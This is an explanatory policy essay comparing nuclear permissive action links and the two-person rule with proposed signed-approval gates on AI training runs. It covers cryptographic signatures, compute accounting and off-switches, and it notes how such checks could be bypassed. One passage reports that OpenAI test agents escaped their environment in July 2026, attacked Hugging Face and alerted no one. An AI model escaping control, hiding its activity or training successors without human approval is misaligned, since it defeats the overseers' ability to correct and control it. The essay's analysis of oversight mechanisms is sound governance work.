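# Permissive action links and the two-person rule as precedents for approval gates on AI training

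## What it means to require approval before a training run

An approval gate is a control that physically or technically stops an action until someone presents valid authorization. The United States has used such gates on nuclear weapons for decades. A permissive action link (PAL), a device in or on a weapon, prevents arming or launch until an operator enters the right code, and a separate two-person rule forbids anyone to handle the weapon alone. Some researchers and legislators now want a comparable control on the training of large AI models, so that computers could not start a training run until the right people had approved it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sketches one version, a shared "start switch" with chips that process a job only after every party with a vote has signed it. The paper names PALs as the precedent,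 but it calls the scheme speculative and says that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

### Training runs and the machines that do them

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computing job in which software sets or changes those numbers. For a language model, the job is mostly prediction. The network guesses the next word in a passage of text, and the software measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over an enormous quantity of text. The result is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy. For the largest openly released models, the file is about one terabyte, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*.

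Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A large run would take too long on one chip, so developers connect thousands of AI chips into a cluster that works as one machine for the run and usually sits in a single data centre.

Many people share a cluster, and a program called the scheduler decides which jobs run on which machines. An engineer submits a request that names the program, the number of chips and the time it will need. The scheduler checks that the account may use that many chips, places the job in a queue, and starts the program on all the machines it needs once enough are free. In ordinary use, the scheduler checks accounts, quotas and capacity, but not whether anyone senior thinks the run is a good idea.

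A training run might use 10^26 FLOP on chips that can each deliver 10^15 FLOP a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so we assume they achieve 40% of that speed.

10^26 FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 100,000 chips = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The run takes about 69 million chip-hours, the unit data centres use for their accounts. The total is the same however many chips the developer uses, so the run would take nearly 8,000 years on one chip or 289 days on ten thousand.

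President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached that threshold. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. On the example cluster, a run a year later that matched the original model's ability would take just under ten days at the slow end of that range and about twelve hours at the fast end. Both runs would fall below a 10^26 threshold.

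Proposals for controlling AI development often focus on chips. Sastry and colleagues explain that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which people can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that governments can count and suppliers can withhold, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones.

### What a signature proves

Approval has to reach a machine in a form the machine can check, and the usual candidate is a digital signature, a code that proves who approved a message and that the message has not changed. The signer holds two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. Software reduces the message to a short fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and combines the fingerprint with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message,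 but nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one.

For the example run, the message might contain the fingerprint of the training program, the name of the cluster, limits of 100,000 chips and 10^26 FLOP, and an expiration date. If an engineer later substitutes a different program, its fingerprint will not match and the signature will not cover it.

A valid signature shows only that someone used the secret key. That person could be a thief, and even the key's owner may not have read or understood the request. A matching fingerprint shows that a program is the same one, but not what it will do. Some schemes require several key holders to take part, such as four of six, which makes one stolen key or one careless signer less dangerous.

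### A gate and a record, on the same request

Suppose that on a Monday morning someone submits the example run with no approval attached.

On a cluster with an approval gate, a training job cannot start until someone with a key signs for that program and that amount of computing. The scheduler or the chips themselves check for a valid signature before running the job.

An approval record is evidence that someone approved an action. Others can inspect it later, but it does not itself stop the action. On a cluster that keeps only approval records, an unapproved training run still starts, and an inspector who goes through the files will find a large run with no matching approval. Sastry and colleagues describe a version for chips that log their own work in a form that protects trade secrets, so that a regulator can check afterwards whether the developer kept to the rules.

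How much the difference matters depends largely on how often the inspector looks. One who reads the logs every week would find the unapproved run with about three weeks left, in time for someone to stop it. One who comes once a year would probably find a finished model. Barnett argues that this is very late, because a developer cannot convincingly prove that it has deleted every copy, and a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few.

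Signed approvals don't reveal a run that nobody declared, so inspectors also need an independent record of what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activity, outsiders check the registry by re-running some of the declared jobs, and the data centre then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 876 million chip-hours a year, and the example run uses 69 million, so inspectors could rule out a hidden run of that size only after accounting for more than 92% of the year's chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart think that most methods of this kind still need years of research.

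A gate can delay a legitimate run. If a key holder is ill or a signing server fails, the run waits, and each day of waiting idles 2.4 million chip-hours unless other work can fill the gap. A gate also creates a record, because every job that passes through it carries its signature, but a cluster can keep excellent records without blocking any unapproved runs.

A legal duty to obtain permission is not by itself a permissive action link or a two-person rule, because a company that ignored it could still start the training run and would face the consequences afterwards. Stan (2026) reported in *Civilizational extinction risk*, without having seen the text, that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, was planning a bill in September 2026 under which a new federal agency would license the training of the most advanced models. That licence would be a gate only if somebody built the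 check into the machines. The 2023 executive order required still less, since companies had to notify the government but did not have to wait for an answer.

### Starting and stopping

An approval gate keeps a training run from starting until a person approves it. Several bills would also require an emergency off-switch, which is easy to confuse with a gate. A run with only an off-switch continues until someone stops it, so the switch's usefulness depends on someone noticing trouble in time.

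In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the software repository Hugging Face. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* recounts that no agent alerted a researcher, and that OpenAI did not detect the activity until one of the targets had begun to track it. Until then, nobody at OpenAI would have known to use an off-switch. An approval gate on training would not have helped at that point either, because the model had already been trained. It could only have applied earlier, to the decision to train the model.

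Sastry and colleagues discuss a proposed device that falls between the two, a chip that carries a signed, limited permission to operate. A regulator renews the permission periodically, and if it lapses, the chip stops or slows down. If each permission lasted seven days, the example run would need four renewals after the first permission, and the regulator could end the run by not renewing.

### Why the question arises

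Scientists from China and the West met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on catastrophic risks from AI. The Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the resulting declaration, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes several things that no AI system should be able to do. The first is to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so an AI agent that launched the training of its own successor without that approval would cross the line.

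The signatories asked that systems not be *able* to do this without approval, which is stricter than it first appears. If a system improves itself on Monday and an auditor discovers the missing approval in June, the system was evidently able to do it. Read literally, the condition calls for something like a gate. But the enforcement measure the signatories wanted immediately was national registration of large training runs, which is closer to a record. Registration would let governments see the runs and give them some means of halting dangerous models. The signatories did not define who must approve, what that person must know, or how anyone else could tell that the approval took place.

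In 2024 that vagueness mattered little, because people wrote the code and submitted the jobs. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build and improve their own successors, has since become a practical matter. The National Law Review article cites one developer's report that AI wrote over 80% of the code it added by May 2026, and that its model led 26% of its internal research and development tasks by August. When an AI agent works through an engineer's account, a scheduler that checks only the account cannot distinguish the agent's decision from the engineer's. A rule that requires human approval therefore needs something only the human can supply, such as a signature made with a key the agent cannot reach, though a person could still sign whatever the agent puts forward.

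Proposals multiplied in the autumn of 2026, and most of them depend on a means of verification that does not yet exist. Khanna's bill would forbid models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that the governments want common standards and possibly an international institution to make verification possible; the United States and China did not take part. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a group of civil-society organizations objected that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits" and asked for a threshold that an independent party could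 verify.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, included "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among the principles for legislation he proposed in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the details include a risk assessment before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. That wait is two to three times as long as the example run, so a company that ignored it could finish training a successor before the wait ended. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company's job logs could confirm the delay, but people without access to them have to rely on his statement.

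A control on large training runs would still cover only part of what the Beijing signatories described. Developers also improve models after the main training run, by training them further on narrower data or on human feedback. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that this work typically takes much less computing. An AI system that improved itself in small steps might never submit a job large enough to need a signature.

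There are three main positions on what to do about large training runs. Supporters of a gate want clusters or chips that cannot start such a run until the required people have signed an approval. Supporters of record-keeping would let the run start and have inspectors compare signed approvals with logs of what the chips did. Opponents of authorization controls in chips argue that any mechanism that can block a run gives too much power to whoever controls it and is a valuable target for attackers.

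## How permissive action links and the two-person rule control nuclear weapons

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official US Department of Defense handbook, defines permissive action links (PALs) to include the coded device and any outside cables and equipment that activate parts within the weapon. The term therefore covers both a simple dial lock over a socket and a microprocessor deep inside a bomb. The two-person rule applies whether or not a weapon has a PAL.

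### A safety switch and a custody problem

The first PAL grew out of work to prevent accidents. In 1959 engineers at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, were adding environmental sensing devices to warheads bound for Europe. These devices hold the arming circuit open until they detect the conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a missile in flight. Demolition charges were difficult to protect this way because soldiers carry them to a target and leave them there, and nothing about that journey is distinctive enough for a sensor to detect.

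According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, the Sandia engineer Donald Wilkes had invented a switch that could supply the missing condition artificially. The switch sat inside the weapon case and closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Stevens, who worked at Sandia for three decades but not on PALs, calls the series "a code, but not in a cryptographic sense". To prevent accidents, the pulses only had to be unlike anything a fire or short circuit might produce.

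In 1960 two of Wilkes's colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described the switch in a routine briefing to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory. That December Agnew travelled to Europe as scientific adviser to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress. The United States was sending many nuclear weapons to its NATO allies' bases, some for use on allied aircraft and missiles, on the understanding that Americans would keep custody of the warheads.

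The committee found that U.S. custody of the bombs could be very weak in practice. At some airfields, allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs, ready to take off at a moment's notice and guarded by a single American sentry on the runway. In one often-repeated account, a sentry told the visitors that he would shoot a pilot who tried to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. Members of the committee asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of such weapons, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), which reprints a briefing from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

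Agnew saw that the Sandia switch could resolve the complaint, because a pilot who did not know the code could not use the bomb even with it under his wing. On 5 January 1961, about two weeks before John F. Kennedy became president, the laboratories sent Washington a memorandum in which Agnew proposed putting a decoder in an inaccessible part of the weapon, with a cable running to a connector that a crew could reach. The decoder would interrupt the arming circuits until it received the right signal through the cable. Later that year Agnew took an early version to a closed hearing of the joint committee. Two custodians would plug in a control box and enter four digits, and neither would know the whole code.

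Kennedy made PALs national policy, but contrary to a common belief, neither he nor his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, originated them. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) and *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) both identify concern about allies, rather than the commonly assumed rogue American general, as the original reason for the locks. Sandia National Laboratories' historical timeline dates the PAL to 1960 and gives its purpose as preventing unauthorized use, which merges Wilkes's accident switch with the purpose Agnew gave it.

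Sandia's engineers first called the permissive action link a "Prescribed Action Link". Stevens recounts that the armed services insisted on "Permissive" while officials were arguing over civilian and military control. Bellovin says the original name was "Prohibited Action Link", but congressional correspondence from the period also uses "Prescribed".

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy's staff took up the problem within weeks of his inauguration. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*, a catalogue of presidential security directives, has an entry from April 1961 on protecting nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use. Between that spring and the following winter, three committees led by military officers or Pentagon officials studied whether hardware would help. Stevens reports that some of the studies recommended no device, on the view that guards and procedures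 were enough. Kennedy was not satisfied, and documents that OpEdNews reprinted show that in August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, he asked for urgent measures to strengthen control of the weapons in NATO.

On 29 May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, sent him a review of what could be done quickly. Wiesner set out four objectives for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stop a single deranged individual;
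2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority during a crisis or in combat;
4. make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought existing arrangements already met the first objective at least in part. Nobody could yet fully meet the fourth, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He wrote that the available equipment "leaves something to be desired", but he expected it to give probably decisive protection against deranged individuals and to deter troops from acting on their own.

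Wiesner proposed two kinds of lock. Larger missile warheads and most aircraft bombs would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so as a stopgap technicians would cover the socket for the arming plug with a mechanical combination lock. Crews would keep the arming plugs for those bombs, short-range missiles and the eight-inch artillery shell in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that the Army might place far forward.

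He also gave Kennedy five options for how far to extend the programme, with the Atomic Energy Commission's estimates of cost and time.

| Option | Weapons covered | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Warheads for Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
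| III | Option II plus the weapons for British delivery systems in Britain | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Option III plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Option IV plus weapons for American forces in Britain and for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Eight days later Kennedy signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) and chose the fifth option. The committee had complained about allies, but Kennedy's order applied equally to American forces. Of the option's cost, $13.2 million, more than half, was for locks on weapons for American forces' own use. Kennedy also told the Atomic Energy Commission to study more advanced devices urgently.

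Wiesner pointed out that the order left open how much control the locks would give. Any level of command could hold the numbers that opened them, from a distant headquarters to the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held them, the weapon would be as ready as before and no better controlled. Wiesner called this a problem of communication and management. A headquarters could keep the system simple by sending the number wherever it could already send an order to fire, or make it more complicated and more secure by giving different weapons different numbers.

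### Why commanders resisted

The always/never requirement for nuclear weapons is that a weapon must always work when the president authorizes its use and must never detonate otherwise. For the "never" half, the Department of Defense requires that the chance of premature detonation be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in any credible accident. The same criteria include no figure for deliberate misuse. Such a figure would probably be hard to calculate, because a thief can study a weapon's safeguards and adapt to them, unlike an accidental hazard such as lightning.

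Every lock adds something that can fail when the weapon is needed. Suppose a commander has 1,000 weapons and one lock in 200 fails to open when given the right code. He loses the use of about five weapons, which he could probably accept. But if the message with the code never arrives, he loses the use of all 1,000. Wiesner thought the locks too simple to make the weapons themselves less reliable, but he acknowledged that a weapon would not work without the code. Elliott describes the resulting tradeoff in deciding who holds the codes. If a single headquarters has them all, an enemy could disable the whole arsenal by destroying that headquarters or cutting its communications, but the further down the chain of command the codes go, the more likely someone is to steal or misuse one.

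Many officers also resented the suggestion that the military needed locks against itself, Bellovin writes, and feared for the reliability of their weapons. The first equipment's batteries and chargers did prove unreliable in the field, and Sandia sent two engineers to Europe to help crews work around the faults and to report design changes back to the laboratory. Stevens credits the engineers with calming some of the anger, but adds that some retired officers still held a grudge because they believed that civilians had forced the hardware on them and that it endangered their missions.

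According to Bellovin, a military argument changed the generals' minds about the locks. Short-range weapons are more useful near the front line in a sudden invasion, but the enemy might capture them there. Locks inside the weapons meant commanders could move them forward without giving Soviet troops bombs they could fire.

"Always" and "never" also conflicted inside the weapon, because the safety switches and the PAL both interrupt the arming circuit but must close at different times. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. A use-control switch such as the PAL should close as soon as possible after authorization arrives, so that the crew is ready. Sandia therefore kept the two kinds of switch physically separate and assigned them to different departments.

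The B61-5 bomb had a newer safety switch that closed only on a distinctive signal, but the ageing F-4 fighters on alert in Europe had no equipment to send that signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it on the ground when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead had the crew bypass the switch when they loaded the bomb. The aircraft then stood on alert with only one of the bomb's two main protections against accidental detonation in place.

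### Years of installation, and the question of Minuteman

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs, and on Kennedy's instructions the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. The date some accounts give for the end of installation of the NATO locks, September 1962, three months after Kennedy ordered them, must therefore be wrong. Wiesner had estimated that the option Kennedy chose would take until August 1964.

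In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963; number 230 in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Papers of President Kennedy*) put the permissive action link (PAL) programme ahead of competing work. In November Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for setting nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of those for permissive links. In July 1964 the Department of Defense (1964) sent McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, a modified schedule with requirements for 1964 through 1966. According to Bellovin, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still lacked protection in 1974, and half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

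The custody problem that had produced the PAL did not arise with Minuteman. These long-range missiles stood in silos in the United States under American crews, so a lock could guard only against Americans. The Air Force also needed to be able to launch the missiles within minutes, before an attack could destroy them. The Department of Defense's August 1963 memorandum, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, put off any decision until officials had a report on whether locks were feasible. Elliott recounts that McNamara eventually made sure the missiles got locks, but the Air Force and its critics still dispute how seriously commanders treated the codes.

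### From dial locks to switches inside the warhead

The earliest locks were mechanical. Some had three digits, and later ones had four or five, so two people could each be given half the combination. A lock might cover the hole where a crew had to insert a part, block an electrical circuit, or close off the arming controls. Elliott notes that these locks allowed unlimited attempts, so anyone who stole the weapon and had enough time could try every number.

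Electromechanical and then electronic switches followed, and the weapons laboratories gave them category letters.

| Category | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 digits | Switch for missile warheads; the crew plugs in a portable control box on the ground |
| B | 4 digits | Switch for aircraft bombs; the crew can operate it from the cockpit |
| C | 6 digits | Locks up after too many wrong codes |
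| D | 6 digits | Accepts several different codes; some unlock the weapon, and others serve for training or disablement |
| F | 12 digits | Longer code, with disablement after repeated wrong entries |

Published lists of the categories differ. Some include A, B, C, D and F, while most leave out C, which may have been only a late model of B. None includes an E. Some accounts also give Category A a five-digit code. Elliott assigned Category D to five of the thirteen weapon types in the American stockpile of about 2005 and Category F to three. He listed the category as "unknown" for the other five, which were the warheads on land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

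The designers limited the number of tries because a thief with unlimited tries could work through every short code. At ten seconds an attempt, trying every four-digit code would take about 28 hours, and trying every six-digit code would take just under four months. Twelve digits would take more than 300,000 years. If a switch locks up after ten wrong entries, a thief who guesses at random has one chance in 1,000 against four digits and one in 100,000 against six. The real number of permitted tries is secret. Category D switches accept multiple codes, which helps a guesser slightly. According to one description, the switch has six valid unlocking codes, so ten guesses would have about one chance in 17,000 of success. The multiple codes let a headquarters give each group of weapons a shared code and unlock one group with a single message.

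A thief who cannot guess the code may try to wire around the lock. Bypassing the early devices was difficult but possible, and Bellovin reports that designers gave some of them false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Later designers put the switch deep inside the weapon. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory concluded in 1961 that they could not build an indestructible lock and set out instead to make a weapon that tampering would ruin. By 1964 they had shown that this was possible.

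Two kinds of equipment can disable a nuclear weapon today, though not every weapon has them. A command disablement system lets a person deliberately break essential components without an explosion. An active protection system needs nobody present. According to the Department of Defense, it senses an attempt to reach critical parts and automatically damages or destroys them. A thief would then have nuclear material but no working bomb. This comes close to the fourth of Wiesner's objectives, which he told Kennedy in 1962 was out of reach.

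### What the code does inside the weapon

The government has kept the internal workings of PALs secret, so public accounts of the cryptography rest on inference. Bellovin, a computer-security researcher who was then at AT&T and has never held a security clearance, worked from safety literature and partly censored documents. His main hypothesis is that a PAL controls switches on the high-voltage path to the detonators. An implosion bomb cannot produce a nuclear explosion unless a powerful electrical pulse fires its explosives. He suggests that the first models used rotors, like those in Second World War cipher machines, and that newer ones use a microprocessor, which might supply the key for decoding signals from the weapon's flight sensors. Agnew's 1961 memorandum supports the general idea, since the decoder it proposed interrupted arming circuits, but it is not evidence of how later models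 work.

Another theory is that the weapon stores the precise timing of its detonators in encrypted form, so that without the code the explosives would fire in the wrong order. Bellovin doubts this because designers already struggle to produce an even shock wave, and modern bombs that fire at only two points have few timings to hide.

Bellovin also doubts that PALs use public-key cryptography, which includes digital signatures. About thirty years after Kennedy's order, Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a gathering at Sandia that the order had led the agency to invent public-key methods in the 1960s. Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia cryptographer who had written a history of PALs, agreed with him. Bellovin obtained the order and found no mention of public-key cryptography. He considers codes of six or twelve digits far too short for any known public-key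 system, and he learned that engineers built a public-key prototype in the late 1980s but never deployed it. To reconcile the accounts, he suggests that the need to prove an arming order was genuine may have led the NSA to digital signatures, even if the locks never used them.

On this reading, a PAL code is a shared secret, unlike a digital signature. Anyone who knows the code can open the lock, and the lock does not identify who entered it.

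### Who counts as the second person

The two-person rule in the Department of Defense handbook requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must have a security clearance, be certified under a reliability programme, know the task, and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorized action during it.

Certification starts with a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of the person's file, proof of professional qualifications, and an interview in which the candidate can disclose anything that might count against them. One official then decides whether the person is reliable enough. Reviews continue while the person holds the job, and anyone who no longer meets the standard loses the job.

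The two-person rule requires the second person to understand the task as well as be present. If a technician is replacing a component in a bomb, an armed guard at the door may have every clearance and still not count, because he would not notice if the technician connected the wrong cable. Someone who knows the procedure but is in the next room doesn't count either, since they cannot see the work. The rule is meant to catch honest mistakes as much as sabotage, and a second technician who watched only for suspicious behaviour would miss most of the mistakes.

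During maintenance, no physical mechanism requires the two technicians to agree. The weapon does not detect a wrong action by one of them, so protection depends on the other noticing it and speaking up or intervening. The rule requires a competent witness to be present in time to object, which does not count as an approval gate under the definitions used for training runs.

The equipment at a Minuteman launch centre requires two officers to agree. When a launch order arrives, they compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. Each also has a launch key, and the officers must turn their keys at the same time in keyholes too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre has to do the same before the missiles will launch. One officer can stop a launch by doing nothing, unlike a technician,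 who has to step in to stop a colleague's mistake.

The two-person rule is weakest when both people want the same wrong thing or share the same false belief. Screening makes the first case less likely but does little about the second. For example, two careful officers who receive a convincing forged order might both turn their keys in good faith.

### Authority, plurality and origin

Permissive action link codes, the two-person rule and authenticated orders each protect against something different, though people often group them together as "launch codes".

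A commander can prevent the use of a weapon by withholding its PAL code, no matter how many people have physical control of the weapon. But the code works for anyone who enters it, so it protects the weapon only while it stays secret, and it doesn't show who sent it.

The two-person rule prevents one person from performing a sensitive action alone, but it does not give the pair authority to act. Two certified technicians cannot arm a bomb without its code, and two missile officers need a launch code from outside as well as their keys.

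Before a crew acts, it authenticates the order by checking that it came from the president or someone to whom the president has delegated the power. Bellovin explains that the president carries a card with codes for this purpose, and that neither the card nor the briefcase of attack plans that travels with him contains PAL codes. Air Force bases hold the PAL codes in encrypted form. He guesses that a genuine order might contain the key to decrypt them, in which case the same message would both authenticate the order and unlock the weapon.

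The controls can therefore fail separately. If a spy copies a PAL code, the crew should still refuse to act without a valid order. If someone forges a convincing order but doesn't have the code, the crew may believe it but still be unable to arm the weapon. A forged order that included a stolen code could defeat both of these controls. The two people at the weapon would then be the last check, and they would see no sign that anything was wrong.

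The Department of Defense names the president as the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons, so no second person has to approve the decision. The two-person rule applies to the people who handle the weapons and carry out the order. An authentic order passes all of these checks even if the president's judgment is bad.

### Forces that went without PALs

For decades, the US Navy's ballistic-missile submarines had no lock that needed an outside code. No foreign troops had custody of their missiles, and a submerged submarine would be hard to capture. The submarines relied on an elaborate form of the two-person rule. The captain and the executive officer had to agree that a launch order was valid, and the launch then required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. But a crew that chose to act together could have launched without an order.

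Slow radio was part of the difficulty. Bellovin notes that extremely low frequency signals, which can reach a submerged boat, carried about one bit a minute. On that channel alone, a twelve-digit code of about 40 bits would take 40 minutes to arrive, and a modern 512-bit digital signature would take more than eight hours. A submarine that needed a code to fire might be unable to do so for most of a war.

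The Navy added a use-control system to its submarine missiles by 1997, and crews now need an outside code to launch. The Department of Defense classes this system as coded control of the weapon system, separate from PALs, though some histories describe it as the arrival of PALs on submarines. In coded control, the code unlocks the missile's launch equipment and need not act on anything inside the warhead. Land-based missiles and heavy bombers are in the same class. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs on their bombs before take-off, but the aircrew still could not use the weapons until they received an authorization code in flight.

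Kennedy's 1962 order included bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters, but according to later accounts, the Navy's weapons at sea had no PALs, and locks were used only when some of them, such as nuclear depth charges, came ashore. The order also covered American weapons on British delivery systems, but not bombs that Britain built itself.

Bellovin writes that the United States offered permissive action link technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, but the Soviets declined it, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". They divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer so that each could watch the other two.

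## The case for requiring a signed authorization before training starts

Supporters of an approval gate want the machines that train an AI model to block training until the right people have agreed, so that enforcement does not rely only on people watching other people. Under what Sastry and colleagues call multiparty control, any party with a vote can prevent a training run by declining to sign. The voters might be the developer, its own government and a foreign government worried about what the developer is building.

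The paper lists multiparty control as one of several ways to enforce rules through chips. Another is to physically limit how chips connect to one another, which would make very large clusters impractical and would not require an approval step. The paper describes these measures, but its 19 authors differ widely on which of them, if any, would be desirable, so they do not jointly endorse multiparty control.

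Permissive action links (PALs) are a useful precedent because they separated possession of a weapon from the ability to use it. Neither a law nor an inspector physically prevents a company with a building full of AI chips from starting a training run. The early lock that Harold Agnew showed Congress is an especially close precedent for signed authorization, because no single custodian knew its whole code. Digital signatures would improve on that lock by identifying the key that approved a run.

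### Harms that nobody can undo

The first argument for a gate is that it acts before there is a model to copy. If Barnett is right that a developer cannot prove it has deleted every copy of a model, an inspector who finds a training run afterwards can fine the company but may not be able to get the model back.

Requiring authorization before training assumes that training creates the danger, rather than a later decision to release the model. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face offers some support for this assumption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a control that applied only at release would not have prevented it.

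The argument also assumes that the signers can recognize a dangerous run before it starts, which is harder because there is no model to test yet. The signers can see the program, the amount of computing, the developer's security and the results of its earlier models. They could reasonably refuse a company that had no way to protect the finished model from theft. But they cannot see an ability that will first appear halfway through the run. They could avoid this problem by refusing every run above a certain size, but that would be a pause on large runs rather than a judgment about each one.

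In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed building such a pause into the hardware. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train the most advanced models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. These chips would have no key to steal or abuse, but nobody could approve a worthwhile training run on them either. Ending production would not by itself affect the training chips already in data centres.

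Sastry and colleagues recommend controls on computing only for risks that justify acting in advance, and a rough calculation shows why that limit matters. Suppose developers start 50 runs a year, each the size of the example run, and the gate leaves each cluster of 100,000 chips idle for three days while the signers decide. The delays waste 360 million chip-hours a year, or $720 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. To pay for itself, the gate has to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm by 72 percentage points, or the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.072 points, about one chance in 1,400. The calculation leaves out any damage key holders might do by abusing their power, which worries opponents of such controls.

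### Not having to trust the developer

A company can leave a training run out of its own reports or go back on a promise to wait. A gate that requires a signed authorization would block unauthorized training even if the developer were dishonest, provided the developer could not remove it.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, makes a similar case about chips abroad. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk he gave soon after he and other members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, he described a data centre in Singapore. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had inspected it and found everything in order, but when inspectors returned a week or two later, the building was empty. Foster gave no name or date, and we can't tell from his story how often this happens. He concluded that governments need a way to detect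 smuggled chips and a way to disable them.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) argues that direct physical control of data centres would be the simplest way to govern AI chips, but that commercial and strategic interests often put powerful chips in places with little oversight, where people can steal them or use them without permission. It therefore proposes building an off-switch into the chip. Agnew reasoned similarly about American bombs on allied airfields.

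The requirement works only if whoever has the chips can't tamper with or bypass the check, and enough chips contain it. A developer with 100,000 older chips that lack the check could finish the example run in 29 days without authorization.

The check also has to cover the companies most likely to attempt a dangerous run. Foster's main concern is smuggling, and he suggested more or less trusting a company such as Google in the United States while looking more carefully at data centres in countries with "intermediate levels of trust". A gate on training could not exempt American companies, because they include some of the largest developers. Kennedy's 1962 order similarly included American forces.

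### Refusing without an investigation

Under a record-keeping system, an official who wants to stop an unapproved run has to find it, establish that it broke a rule and order the developer to stop. The developer can contest each step while the run continues. If training requires a signed authorization, the official only has to withhold the signature. The developer has to make the case for the run, and the run doesn't start if it doesn't.

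This shift in effort is valuable when the regulator has fewer staff and less technical knowledge than the companies it oversees. It also lets a regulator block a run by being slow. A deadline would protect developers from this, but if the chips accepted a run automatically after 30 days without an answer, an overworked office would end up approving runs it had never examined. A deadline that only gave the developer a right to appeal would keep the run blocked until somebody made a decision. Sastry and colleagues ask for "substantive and procedural safeguards" on any control of this kind, and an appeal with a time limit would be one such safeguard.

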